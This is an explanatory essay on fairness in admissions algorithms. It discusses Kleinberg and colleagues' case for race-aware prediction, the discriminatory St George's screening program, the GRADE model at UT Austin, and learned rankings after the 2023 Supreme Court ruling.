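Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend one measure over another, and the mathematics does not settle the choice. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect the measures to what individuals would want. Equal error rates matter before the decision. In the example, a future graduate has an 89% chance of acceptance in group A and 67% in group B, and a future non-graduate has 33% and 11%, so everybody would be better off in group A. Predictive parity matters after the decision. It means that accepted students from both groups are equally likely to graduate, so nobody has grounds to think less of an acceptance because of the student's group.

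Which fairness measure matters most also depends on how the score is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, while calibration may matter most for a score that a doctor reads and applies with a single cut-off. By the same reasoning, a college might equalise the rate of missed students across groups in an early-warning system, and the rate of wrong rejections in admissions. Advisers who read the scores themselves need the scores to be calibrated.

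A model that satisfies the chosen measures may still be unfair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the data about two groups differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of measures and fail another. They add that whether such a difference matters depends on the decision.

The theorem also takes the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops this assumption, since people may change their behaviour in response to how an algorithm treats them. Colleges can also change graduation rates directly through teaching and support. If tutoring raised group B's rate from 40% to 50%, the base-rate gap would halve. With the same amount of prediction error, the average gap in scores would also halve.

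## Kleinberg et al.: whether an admissions model should know an applicant's race

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a college that withholds applicants' race from an admissions model to prevent racial bias can harm the applicants it wants to protect. They think the college should give the model every input that makes its predictions more accurate, including race, and then pursue fairness when it uses those predictions to choose students.

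### One ranking for two planners

Kleinberg and colleagues compare two planners with the same number of places to fill. An efficient planner cares only about how well the admitted students will do at college. An equitable planner also wants to admit more students from a disadvantaged group. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that both planners should rank applicants with the most accurate predictor available and need to differ only in their cut-offs. The efficient planner uses one cut-off for everybody, while the equitable planner may set a lower one for the disadvantaged group.

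The proof works by swapping applicants. Suppose an equitable planner has 500 places and wants 100 for group B, the disadvantaged group. If the planner has admitted a member of group B with a 65% predicted chance of success and rejected another with 70%, swapping them raises the expected performance of the class and keeps the number from group B at 100. The planner can repeat such swaps until group B's 100 places go to its members with the highest predictions, and can do the same with the 400 places for group A. The preference for equity therefore affects how many places each group receives, but not the order of applicants within a group.

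Each swap depends on knowing which of two applicants is more likely to succeed, so a less accurate predictor leads to worse choices. With enough data, adding race as an input can't make the best predictor less accurate, because the model can give it no weight if it doesn't help.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, reach the same result from a different starting point. Their planner doesn't value the mix of students in itself, but gives extra weight to the success of students from the disadvantaged group. If ψ is a group's weight and τ is the same for all groups, the planner admits an applicant when:

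ψ × predicted chance of success > τ

Each group's cut-off is therefore τ / ψ. If τ is 75% and the weights are 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, the cut-offs are 75% and 60%.

Both versions assume that the college may set a separate cut-off for each group. If it must use a single cut-off, an accurate prediction that a group is less likely to succeed will reduce that group's admissions, so an equitable planner might prefer a less accurate model.

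### How a blind model can underrate an applicant

Withholding race from an admissions model can distort its predictions. Suppose a model predicts success, defined as earning good grades at college. Every applicant in group A has had test coaching, which raises scores without making anyone a better student, and nobody in group B has. A member of group B is then better prepared than a member of group A with the same score. The application does not mention coaching, so a model without data on race cannot adjust for the difference.

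| Test score | Group A (900 at each score) | Group B (100 at each score) | Race-blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 60% succeed | 70% succeed | 61% |
| 1150 | 65% succeed | 75% succeed | 66% |

A race-blind model must give everyone with the same score the same prediction, the average for both groups together. Because group A is nine times as large, the prediction is nearly right for its members but 9 points too low for group B. The college would choose a member of group A with a score of 1150 over a member of group B with 1100, although the second applicant is more likely to succeed. A race-aware model would reverse the order, making the class stronger and more diverse.

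A college could also correct this particular mistake with a blind model and separate cut-offs, because all of group B's predictions are too low by the same amount. But separate cut-offs can't correct a wrong order within a group. If half of group B had coaching, test scores would be a poorer guide to ability in group B, and school grades would deserve more weight. A blind model learns its weights mostly from group A, so it might rank a coached member of group B with mediocre grades above an uncoached one with excellent grades. A fixed bonus for group B wouldn't change that order, so the model would need different weights for each group.

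*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example. Two applicants score 1100 on the SAT, one from an affluent suburb of Chicago and the other from a poor neighbourhood with one of the city's highest homicide rates. The second applicant almost certainly needed more effort and persistence to reach that score, but a model without data on their backgrounds has to treat the scores as equivalent. The paper argues that race itself, and not just family income or neighbourhood, is sometimes a relevant predictor.

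### The test on survey data

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on data from the National Education Longitudinal Study of 1988 (NELS), in which the US Department of Education followed a nationally representative sample of pupils from eighth grade until their mid-twenties. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes the test in detail. They used records of 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The inputs included high-school grades, the number of credits in each subject, hours of extracurricular activities and scores on the survey's own tests. The public version of the data has no SAT or ACT scores.

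The models predicted whether a student's college grade average would fall below 2.75, which the researchers describe as "mostly B's". The average fell below 2.75 for 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students. The simulated college admitted half of the sample. It could choose how many of those admitted would be Black by working down separate lists of Black and white students.

The researchers compared a race-aware linear model with a race-blind one and with a model that used high-school measures adjusted so that Black and white students had the same average on each. They then asked how many Black students the college could admit under each model if 14% of the class had low grades. If the college had admitted students at random, about 19% of the class would have had low grades.

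| Model | Black share of the admitted class | Approximate number of Black students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% | 165 of 469 |
| Measures adjusted to equal averages | 11% | 260 of 469 |
| Race-aware | 19% | 450 of 469 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the blind model misranking Black students. They divided these students into ten equal groups by predicted risk of low grades, once with each model. Some students in the blind model's second-riskiest tenth were in the race-aware model's safest tenth. The high-school measures predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, but the blind model had to use the same weights for both. As a result, it rejected some Black students who would have done well and admitted others who did worse.

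The better evidence for the race-aware model is that the students it selected had better grades at any given share of Black students, because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right. Each tenth also contains only about 47 students, so the race-aware model had few cases for learning what predicts success for Black students.

Based on the headcounts in the table, which follow from the sample sizes, the simulated college rejects fewer than 20 Black students at a Black share of 19%. How the model ranks Black applicants therefore hardly matters at that share, and the blind model with separate cut-offs would have selected nearly the same Black students. This makes misranking unlikely to explain the whole difference between 7% and 19%, unless the researchers weighted the percentages in a way that changes these counts. Misranking should matter more at a college that admits a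 smaller proportion of its Black applicants.

### When knowing the group counts against an applicant

Using race can also lower a disadvantaged applicant's prediction. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study what happens when a college simplifies its model by leaving out information. In their example, a college stops using essays, and the disadvantaged group has fewer strong essays because its members attended schools with less money.

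Suppose applicants with strong essays have an 80% chance of success and those with weak essays have a 40% chance, whatever their group. The two groups are the same size, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B write strong essays.

| What the model knows | Prediction for group A | Prediction for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 80% or 40% | 80% or 40% |
| Neither essay nor group | 60% | 60% |
| Group only | 64% | 56% |

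A college that reads essays has no reason to consider an applicant's group. If it stops reading them, group membership helps predict how strong an applicant's essay is, and the most accurate ranking puts everyone in group A ahead of everyone in group B. Members of group B with strong essays lose the most, because they can no longer show their ability.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens generally when a model pools applicants who differ on some inputs and gives each one the pool's average. If one group is disadvantaged and the pools hide real differences, adding group membership makes the ranking more accurate but reduces the disadvantaged group's share of places.

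They also prove that there is always a more complex model that is better on both counts. To find one, they look for a pool in which some members of group B are above the pool's average or some members of group A are below it, and separate these people from the rest. In the example, giving members of group B with strong essays their own score of 80% moves them to the front. The class becomes stronger and includes more of group B.

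The theorems cover only this kind of simplification, but many common methods simplify this way, including short decision trees and models with few inputs. Colleges often favour such models because staff can understand and check them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result means that these models can be less fair, as well as less accurate, than more complex ones.

Whether group B is helped or harmed when the model knows an applicant's group depends on what the file leaves out. Coaching makes group A look better prepared than it is, so knowing the group helps group B. The missing essays would have shown that group A was stronger on average, so knowing the group harms group B. An equitable planner with separate cut-offs benefits from the more accurate model in both cases. A college limited to one cut-off has to find out which effect is larger in its own data. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy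 Frontier* (2024) provides a statistical test for whether completely excluding an input is the best choice.

### Formal fairness rules in a simulated college

Some proposed rules not only withhold race but also restrict its indirect effects, such as those through schooling. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, tested several rules on 100,000 simulated applicants. Members of a target group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered both their preparation for college and their test scores. The college knew only applicants' race and test scores. It valued each admitted student by their chance of graduating, plus 25 percentage points if they belonged to the target group.

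Counterfactual fairness requires that applicants have the same chance of admission as they would have had if they had belonged to another race. Suppose the highest chance any applicant has is 80%. If that applicant had grown up in the other group, they might have had any test score, so the average chance across those scores must also be 80%. Since nobody's chance exceeds 80%, everyone in the other group must have exactly 80%. The same reasoning extends to all the remaining applicants, so the college would have to hold a lottery that ignores test scores. But if race changes every score by the same amount, say 75 points, the college could satisfy this kind of rule with cut-offs 75 points apart.

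Another rule requires equal error rates, judged by whether applicants would graduate if admitted. It did not lead to a lottery, but a different policy would still have given the college both more graduates and more students from the target group. The same was true of every other rule in the simulation. As in the theorem about the two planners, the best policies ranked applicants within each group and used separate cut-offs.

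In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the argument to popular fairness definitions in general. They find that a college following such definitions typically admits a less diverse and less academically prepared class than it could have. They recommend that designers compare the likely consequences of different policies instead of imposing a formal definition.

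This conclusion holds for people who want more graduates and either want more diversity or don't mind it. But for someone who thinks it wrong to treat applicants differently by race, whatever the results, a stronger and more diverse class doesn't justify the separate cut-offs that produced it.

### Grades that mismeasure learning

A race-aware model learns any racial bias in its labels. In the coaching example, 70% of group B's applicants with a score of 1100 earned good grades. Suppose instructors graded group B so harshly that only 50% received good grades for the same work. The race-aware model would predict 50% for them, and the blind model would predict 59%. Both predictions would be too low, but the blind model's would be closer to the truth because it averages the biased grades with group A's.

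Rambachan and colleagues argue that even this is no reason to withhold race. They recommend that the college first predict the recorded grades as accurately as possible, using race, and then adjust the predictions according to what it believes about the grading. If it believes harsh grading lowers group B's figure by 20 points, it can add them back and predict 70%. They prove that, with a lot of data, this approach gives nearly the same result as the best possible use of the records. The college should ignore the records only if it believes they contain no information about what students learned.

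This reply leaves the college to decide how biased the grades are. Its records can't show whether the right correction is 20 points or none, so it has to choose between assumptions, as Friedler and colleagues describe. Giving everyone in group B the same correction also leaves the order within the group unchanged. That order may be wrong if only some instructors grade harshly, for example in certain subjects, and the college would then need to know where the bias occurs.

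Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everybody agrees on the outcome to predict. They acknowledge that people often don't. They mention a health-care algorithm that predicted the cost of treating patients instead of their health and produced large racial disparities. A college faces a similar choice between predicting first-year grades and predicting graduation.

### Enrolled students as stand-ins for applicants

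The results in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* require training data from a random sample of the college's applicants. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out selective labels caused by past discrimination, and call the problem an active area of research.

Including race in the model could make selective labels more harmful. If past admissions officers required outstanding letters only from low-scoring Black applicants, a model that uses race but not the letters will overrate other low-scoring Black applicants. If the officers were less demanding with Black applicants than with others, the model will underrate Black applicants instead.

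*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* points to natural experiments as a way around selective labels, and cites earlier work on bail decisions that used one. A college could do something similar by randomly assigning files to strict and lenient readers. The lenient readers would admit some students whom the strict ones would have rejected, and the college could see how those students did.

The survey data avoid part of this problem because the students attended many colleges, including less selective ones. But the sample still leaves out applicants who never got a place at a four-year college. A grade average of 2.75 may also be harder to earn at some colleges than at others. If Black and white students with similar school records tended to go to different colleges, the race-aware model may have partly learned where students went to college. A single college could not use that information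 to choose among its own applicants.

The high-school measures that Kleinberg and colleagues list include neither family income nor school quality, so their test doesn't show how much race would add to a model that included them. They call the study an empirical example, and it supports the claim that a race-blind model can misrank real students. It is weaker evidence about how much a particular college would gain from using race.

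### Objections to separate cut-offs

If a college sets cut-offs of 75% for group A and 60% for group B, it rejects a member of group A with a 74% chance of success and accepts a member of group B with a 61% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, generally prefer a single cut-off applied to the most accurate predictions. They still want the predictor to use protected characteristics where these matter. For example, women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar criminal histories, so a risk score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow that education may be an exception to the single cut-off, since all students may benefit from a diverse student body.

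One can therefore accept a race-aware predictor but reject separate cut-offs. Group B would still gain in the coaching example but lose in the essay example.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* argues that a model can be used to measure the tradeoffs in an admissions policy, such as how far average grades would fall, if at all, for each increase in diversity. The paper does not claim that this would settle the dispute over affirmative action, but people who disagree about the principle could at least know the size of the tradeoffs they are debating. The paper appeared four years before the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions. It takes no final view on whether the law allows race-aware models, but suggests that courts' discomfort with them may be a mistake.

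A college that may not use race but still wants a diverse class is likely to look for substitutes. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) studied this with data on students at several selective colleges. They found that a colour-blind policy leads colleges to put less weight on academic qualities that predict performance and more on social characteristics that correlate with race. They estimate that this reduces a college's efficiency in the short run about as much as ignoring standardized test scores would. If a college doesn't look for substitutes, the class may become less diverse, as Lee and colleagues found for one university's ranking model.

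The case for letting a model use race also assumes that the college means well. Rambachan and colleagues consider what a regulator should do if some decision-makers want to keep the disadvantaged group out. They propose audits in which each institution discloses its data, training procedure and decision rule. The regulator should then allow every input that helps predict the outcome but ban group membership, which eliminates discrimination in their model. But they assume that group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the other inputs are known. The survey test found that it did, so their result doesn't show that a ban would be best in such a case.

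Even where a ban applies, a college has a reason to keep records of race. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect.

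## Models trained to imitate past selectors: St George's Medical School and GRADE in Texas

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their models on survey records, but two institutions have used models in actual admissions, with their own staff's past decisions as the label. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to screen applicants. From 2013 to 2019, the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) to sort doctoral applications.

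### The program at St George's

St George's had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed, according to the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). About nine in ten rejections therefore came before the interview, when assessors judged the written applications.

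Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and himself an assessor, wanted to save his colleagues this work and make their decisions more consistent. He observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted his program by hand, without machine learning in the modern sense, until it gave similar results. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that the assessors and the program both graded the applicants in 1979. The two sets of grades had a correlation of 90–95%, and by 1982 the program did all the initial screening.

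The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to classify each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". Applicants lost 15 points for a non-European name and about three for being a woman. Franglen included these penalties to make the program's decisions resemble the selectors', according to Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*.

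Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator was entering applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking the administrator to enter the same candidate first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score went from 19 to 37, and a higher score was worse. The 18-point difference matches the sum of the two penalties. The administrator told him that the school would interview the first candidate and reject the second.

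### What the Commission for Racial Equality found

Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated breaches of Britain's Race Relations Act. In 1988, the Commission concluded that the school had illegally discriminated. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The Commission also found that the program "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors".

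The Commission could have served a formal notice on the school but decided not to. St George's cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. In its *Antiracism Statement of Commitment* (2021), the university acknowledged that the medical school had actively discriminated by race as recently as the late 1980s.

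The make-up of the student body had given little sign of a problem. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such figures mean little without the corresponding share of applicants, which nobody could calculate because the form did not record race. The Commission therefore recommended adding a question on racial origin. It also recommended that no one have sole responsibility for any stage of selection, and that all staff who use a selection program find out what it contains.

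Many staff at St George's did not know what was in the program, and the Commission criticised those who did for failing to report the bias. Collier, however, writes that one of them, William Evans, the administrator who showed him the scores, had raised the matter in 1984 and that his line manager had told him to keep it confidential. IEEE Spectrum reports that an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured the reviewers that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

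The program made the discrimination easier to prove. An investigator can read a 15-point penalty in a program, or change one entry and see how the score changes, as Collier did. A human assessor can't judge the same file again without remembering the first time. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, notes that an algorithm can expose discrimination in this way that would otherwise stay hidden.

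A program that copies the average selector can still change who suffers from the bias. Suppose half of the assessors penalised applicants with non-European names by 30 points and the other half didn't penalise them at all. The best imitation would penalise every such applicant by 15 points. The average penalty would be the same, but these applicants could no longer avoid it by getting a fair assessor.

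### How GRADE scored applicants

Austin Waters, a graduate student, and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor in the Texas department, developed GRADE. Applications to the department's doctoral programme had grown from about 250 in 2000 to nearly 650 in 2012, while the number of faculty who could read them had hardly changed. Before GRADE, each file had at least two readers, and some had five.

Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, trained the model on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each with the committee's decision to admit or reject. The inputs included:

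- undergraduate and graduate grades, and scores on the GRE, a standard test for graduate applicants
- the colleges an applicant had attended, which a survey of faculty sorted into "elite", "good" and "other"
- research area and preferred supervisor
- the words used in letters of recommendation.

The developers left out the applicant's statement of purpose because it did not improve the predictions. They also had no reliable way to extract publications, awards, undergraduate subject or the reputation of the letter writers, so they told reviewers to look for these themselves.

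For each college, the model also had a figure based on how its past applicants had fared. The calculation starts from an estimate of the share admitted:

estimated share = (α + admitted) / (α + admitted + β + rejected)

The constants α and β keep the estimate from varying too much when a college has few past applicants. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 9, a college with no past applicants would get an estimate of 10%. If the committee had rejected all 20 previous applicants from a college, the estimate would be 3%, and if it had admitted eight of the 20, 30%. GRADE used a closely related number, the expected log odds. With either number, an applicant's score depended partly on how the committee had judged other applicants from the same college.

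GRADE used logistic regression with a penalty on the weights. Fitting minimised this sum:

total error on past decisions + λ × sum of the absolute weights

The model's error on an applicant is −log of the probability it gave to the committee's actual decision. If the committee admitted someone to whom the model gave a 90% chance of admission, the error is 0.11, and if the model gave only a 10% chance, the error is 2.30. The second term penalizes weights, so an input keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Of the 427 input values, 58 kept a nonzero weight.

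Good undergraduate grades, a high quantitative GRE score and a college with a strong admission record raised the prediction most. Words such as "best", "award" and "research" in letters also raised it, while "good", "class" and "programming" lowered it.

GRADE converted each applicant's predicted probability of admission to a score from 0 to 5, the scale that human reviewers used, based on the applicant's rank among all past and present applicants. For example, an applicant at the 78.8th percentile received 4.0, and one at the 96.8th received 4.5. Reviewers saw this score instead of the probability, along with the applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes. GRADE identified these by replacing each attribute in turn with other applicants' values and measuring the average change in the predicted probability.

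### Who still got a full reading

In 2012, the committee tested GRADE without showing reviewers its scores. In 2013, reviewers saw the scores, which determined how closely they had to read each of the 588 applications.

| GRADE's score | Applications | Required reading |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 ("likely admits") | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 ("possible admits") | 148 | Full review |
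| 3.83 or below ("likely rejects") | 413 | Quick check |

During a check, the reviewer looked for things the model had missed, such as publications. Reviewers who agreed with GRADE did not need to enter a score, and the model's score stood, but those who disagreed had to do a full review. The committee then held a second round for 103 applications that were near the admission boundary or had a large disagreement, and made the final decisions at a meeting.

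A person looked at every file, but the procedure made it easier to agree with the model than to overrule it. The developers estimated that a full review took about 20 minutes and a check about 4, so overruling GRADE took a reviewer roughly 16 extra minutes.

### Accuracy and time savings

The committee admitted 92 of the 588 applicants in 2013, and GRADE predicted 87.1% of the decisions correctly. Waters and Miikkulainen say that this figure means little alone, since a model that rejected every applicant would have been right 84.4% of the time, or for about 16 fewer applicants. GRADE was more useful at the extremes, where it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes and about a tenth of the admitted ones with none.

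Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy, because the committee had seen its scores before deciding. The 2012 season would have been a better test, but the paper reports no accuracy figure for that year.

GRADE saved the committee a lot of time. In 2011, the committee needed 1,125 reviews for 545 applications. In 2013, it needed 362 full reviews for 588 applications, a reduction of 71% per applicant by the developers' count. They estimate that reviewing took 145 hours instead of 549, a saving of 74%. But their count leaves out 150 extra reviews by committee members who ignored the instructions, and their estimate assumes that GRADE made each full review about 25% quicker. With the extra reviews included and no such speed-up, GRADE would still have saved roughly half the reviewing time.

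Waters and Miikkulainen conclude that GRADE saved this time without sacrificing the quality of reviews. They give no figures on how the admitted students performed, so their evidence for quality is that the model and the committee mostly agreed.

### Why agreement with past committees proves little

A model's high agreement with past selectors does not show that it is free of their bias. If St George's interviewed 500 of 2,000 applicants and bias denied 60 people an interview, an unbiased program would interview those 60 in place of 60 others. The biased and unbiased programs would still make the same decision about 1,880 of the 2,000 applicants, or 94%. Removing bias from a program may even lower its agreement with biased selectors.

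Past decisions also reflect factors unrelated to an applicant's ability. GRADE gave lower scores to people who wanted to study artificial intelligence or machine learning, because the department had many strong applicants in those fields and admitted a smaller share of them. The scores were reasonable as forecasts of the committee's decisions, but a reviewer who read them as a measure of quality would have underrated these applicants.

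A Texas professor might look for applicants who will become good researchers, but GRADE predicted only whether the committee would have admitted them. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), few experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help have examined this kind of mismatch. The department could have compared past scores with later results, such as who finished the doctorate, but only for people it admitted. Comparing groups would not have settled whether the scores identified good researchers either, since a model can meet group-fairness criteria and still predict the wrong thing, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out.

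Retraining may not help. Waters and Miikkulainen expected the training data to grow each year with the committee's new decisions, but from 2013 GRADE's scores influenced those decisions. If reviewers deferred to a score that was too low and rejected the applicant, the rejection would enter the training data and appear to confirm the score.

### Why the department dropped GRADE

The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, but few people outside it knew until December. On 30 November, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the system on Twitter. The next day, while Waters and Miikkulainen were presenting GRADE to physicists at the University of Maryland, the Texas department tweeted that it had phased the system out because it was aware that such systems can encode bias.

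The university soon gave another reason in a statement that Texas Standard published, saying that changes in data and software had made GRADE increasingly difficult to maintain. Both reasons may be true. The public criticism can't have caused the decision, because it came months after the department had stopped using the system, though Lee and colleagues attribute the decision to widespread concerns about historical bias.

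Musthafa told Inside Higher Ed that letters and personal statements give applicants with weaker grades a chance to be heard, and that GRADE "throws that out completely". This slightly overstates the problem, because the model did use letters, if only as patterns of words, and reviewers could still open the whole file. But the model ignored personal statements, and reviewers had little time to read them in a four-minute check.

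Steve Rolston, who chaired the Maryland physics department, objected that GRADE had built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. He also doubted that human review was much of a safeguard, because a low score would influence how a reader saw the file. He said one can check whether a model has correctly recognised a dog in a picture, but admissions decisions have no obvious correct answer.

The university replied that GRADE had never made admission decisions and that at least one faculty member had evaluated applicants at every stage. Miikkulainen told The Register that, as far as the developers could measure, the process "did not add biases". The St George's program had not added bias either, but it had reproduced the bias of past selectors.

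### Whether anyone measured bias in GRADE

In one experiment, GRADE's developers gave the model each applicant's gender, ethnicity and national origin, and it assigned zero weight to all three. They took this as evidence that the committee decided on academic merit.

The result is some evidence against a large direct penalty like the one at St George's, but weaker evidence against smaller or indirect effects. The penalty on weights can remove an input that has a small effect, especially if it concerns few applicants. Other inputs can carry the same information, and critics of GRADE gave the names of women's colleges and historically Black universities as examples.

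Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, all equally qualified, and half of the women come from a women's college. The committee admits 10% of that college's graduates and 20% of everyone else. A model trained on these decisions gives gender zero weight, because gender doesn't improve its predictions once the college is included. But the committee admits 15% of the women and 20% of the men, and the model's scores reproduce that gap. Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warn that algorithms can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision-makers. They add, in a passage quoted on the legal review site Jotwell, that it is sometimes impossible to separate legitimate criteria from forbidden ones.

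At St George's, the Commission could identify penalties in the program itself. GRADE's working version had no entry for race or gender, so anyone looking for bias would have had to compare its scores across groups. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell researcher who studied algorithmic bias, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody appeared to have done so. Miikkulainen answered that bias was not yet a mainstream topic in 2013 and that few techniques existed. But comparing average scores needs no special technique, and Lowry and Macpherson had argued in 1988 that acceptances of ethnic-minority students would need monitoring once application forms recorded race.

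The department's reviewers scored applicants in 2012 without seeing GRADE's predictions, so the developers could have checked whether the model underrated some groups relative to those reviewers. They found that when the model disagreed with reviewers, it tended to rate applicants lower, especially those it placed near the bottom. But neither their paper nor the university's public statements show whether the underrated applicants came disproportionately from any group, so both the fears about GRADE and the claim that it was unbiased remain unconfirmed.

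Researchers have since trained other models on past admission decisions, including the ranking model that Lee and colleagues studied, and some have checked them for bias. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, used six years of admissions data to predict whether a large urban university would admit students directly to its School of Science. They examined how leaving out test scores changed the demographics of admitted students, and found persistent biases.

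## Ranking applicants at a selective university after the ban on race-conscious admissions

In *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully discriminated by considering applicants' race. According to *The Goose and the Gander*, a case comment in the Texas Law Review, the ruling rests on two sources of law, the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution and Title VI of the 1964 Civil Rights Act. The majority found that the two admissions programmes had no measurable goals, used race against some applicants, relied on stereotypes and had no end date. It noted that Black students made up 10.0% to 11.7% of those Harvard admitted to the classes of 2009 to 2018, and took this narrow range as a sign that the university was admitting students with racial numbers in mind.

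A college can no longer give a ranking model the applicant's race or set a lower cut-off for one racial group. It may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives, but it must tie any benefit to a personal quality, such as courage in overcoming discrimination.

### Proxies and past decisions

The ruling is less clear about inputs that correlate with race, such as family income or neighbourhood. The majority warned colleges against using essays "or other means" to rebuild the old system, but did not say how to recognise a forbidden substitute. Discourse Magazine's *The End of Race Preference in College Admissions?* calls the use of very close correlates "proxy discrimination" and compares it to the literacy tests of the Jim Crow South. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, carries the piece on its website.

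In October 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to decide what evidence can show that an apparently neutral admissions policy is racially discriminatory, after turning away two similar cases, according to Law360's *Supreme Court To Tackle Admissions Bias Circuit Split*. The case concerns K-12 schools, and Modan (2026), in *Supreme Court takes case on K-12 admissions policies*, expects the ruling to settle a disagreement among appeals courts. The ruling could also affect which inputs a college's model may use.

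The labels also raise a legal question, because the readers who made admissions decisions before 2023 were allowed to consider race. Lee and colleagues point out that using a model trained on those decisions could arguably violate the ruling even if race is not an input, because the model would carry the old preferences forward.

### A learned ranking in place of test scores

Shortly before the ruling, *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) examined a selective university that sorted its applications into top, middle and bottom pools, mainly by test score. Staff read every file, starting with the top pool. The study tested whether a model could form a better top pool without SAT or ACT scores.

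The researchers used 13,248 applications from 2019–20 and trained a model to predict whether the university had admitted each applicant. The method, gradient-boosted decision trees, builds many small decision trees in sequence, each reducing the errors left by the previous ones. The inputs came from the Common App form and included race, sex and parents' education. They had no access to transcripts, recommendation letters or the university's own essay questions.

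The researchers tested the model on 2,650 applications they had held back, including 309 from admitted applicants. The test-based top pool contained 1,509 of these applications, so they compared it with the model's 1,509 highest-ranked ones. "Underrepresented" here means Black, Latino, Native American or Pacific Islander, following the Common App's definition.

| How the top pool was chosen | Share of admitted applicants it contained | Underrepresented share of the pool | Female share of the pool |
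|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| Model | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Model with test scores added | 92.6% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| Model without sensitive inputs | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |

The model's top pool contained about 29 more of the 309 admitted applicants than the test-based top pool did. It was also closer in makeup to the admitted class, which was 26.9% underrepresented and 45.3% female. This advantage is partly due to the researchers fitting the model, but not the test-based sorting, to the same year's decisions. However, staff read the test-based top pool first, which may have led them to admit more people from it.

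The model lost about half of its advantage when the researchers removed the sensitive inputs. But they removed race together with many other inputs, including sex, age, religion, citizenship, family income and region, so the result doesn't show how much race alone contributed.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing admissions officers only which of ten equally large pools an applicant falls into, not the applicant's own predicted chance of admission. The predicted admission rate closely matched the actual rate in each pool, including among women and underrepresented applicants. Individual predictions were much less informative, and those for admitted applicants ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%. In a pool with a 90% admission rate, for example, nine in ten applicants may be certain to get in and the tenth certain not to, for reasons in a letter that the model wasn't given.

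### Removing race from the ranking

The 2024 study by Lee and colleagues tested race separately. It used 59,833 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused university. When the university stopped requiring test scores, it replaced them with machine-generated scores for ordering application files. The researchers trained a similar model on three admission cycles and tested it on the 15,540 applications from the next cycle, 2022–23. They defined the top pool as the highest-ranked 20%.

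They then retrained the model without the 12 inputs that describe race and ethnicity. A second version left out the intended major, to show the effect of removing an ordinary input. A third left out all 29 inputs that applicants cannot control, including race, sex, citizenship and family background.

| Model | Underrepresented share of the top pool | Low-income share | Admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
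| All inputs | 53% | 31% | 47% |
| Without race | 20% | 26% | 49% |
| Without intended major | 52% | 32% | 46% |
| Without uncontrollable inputs | 15% | 16% | 46% |

Removing race from the model reduced the share of underrepresented applicants in the top pool from 53% to 20%. These applicants made up about 16% of all applicants, so the model with race put roughly 65% of them in the top pool, compared with 11% of everyone else. Without race, the model put about 25% of underrepresented applicants and 19% of everyone else in the top pool.

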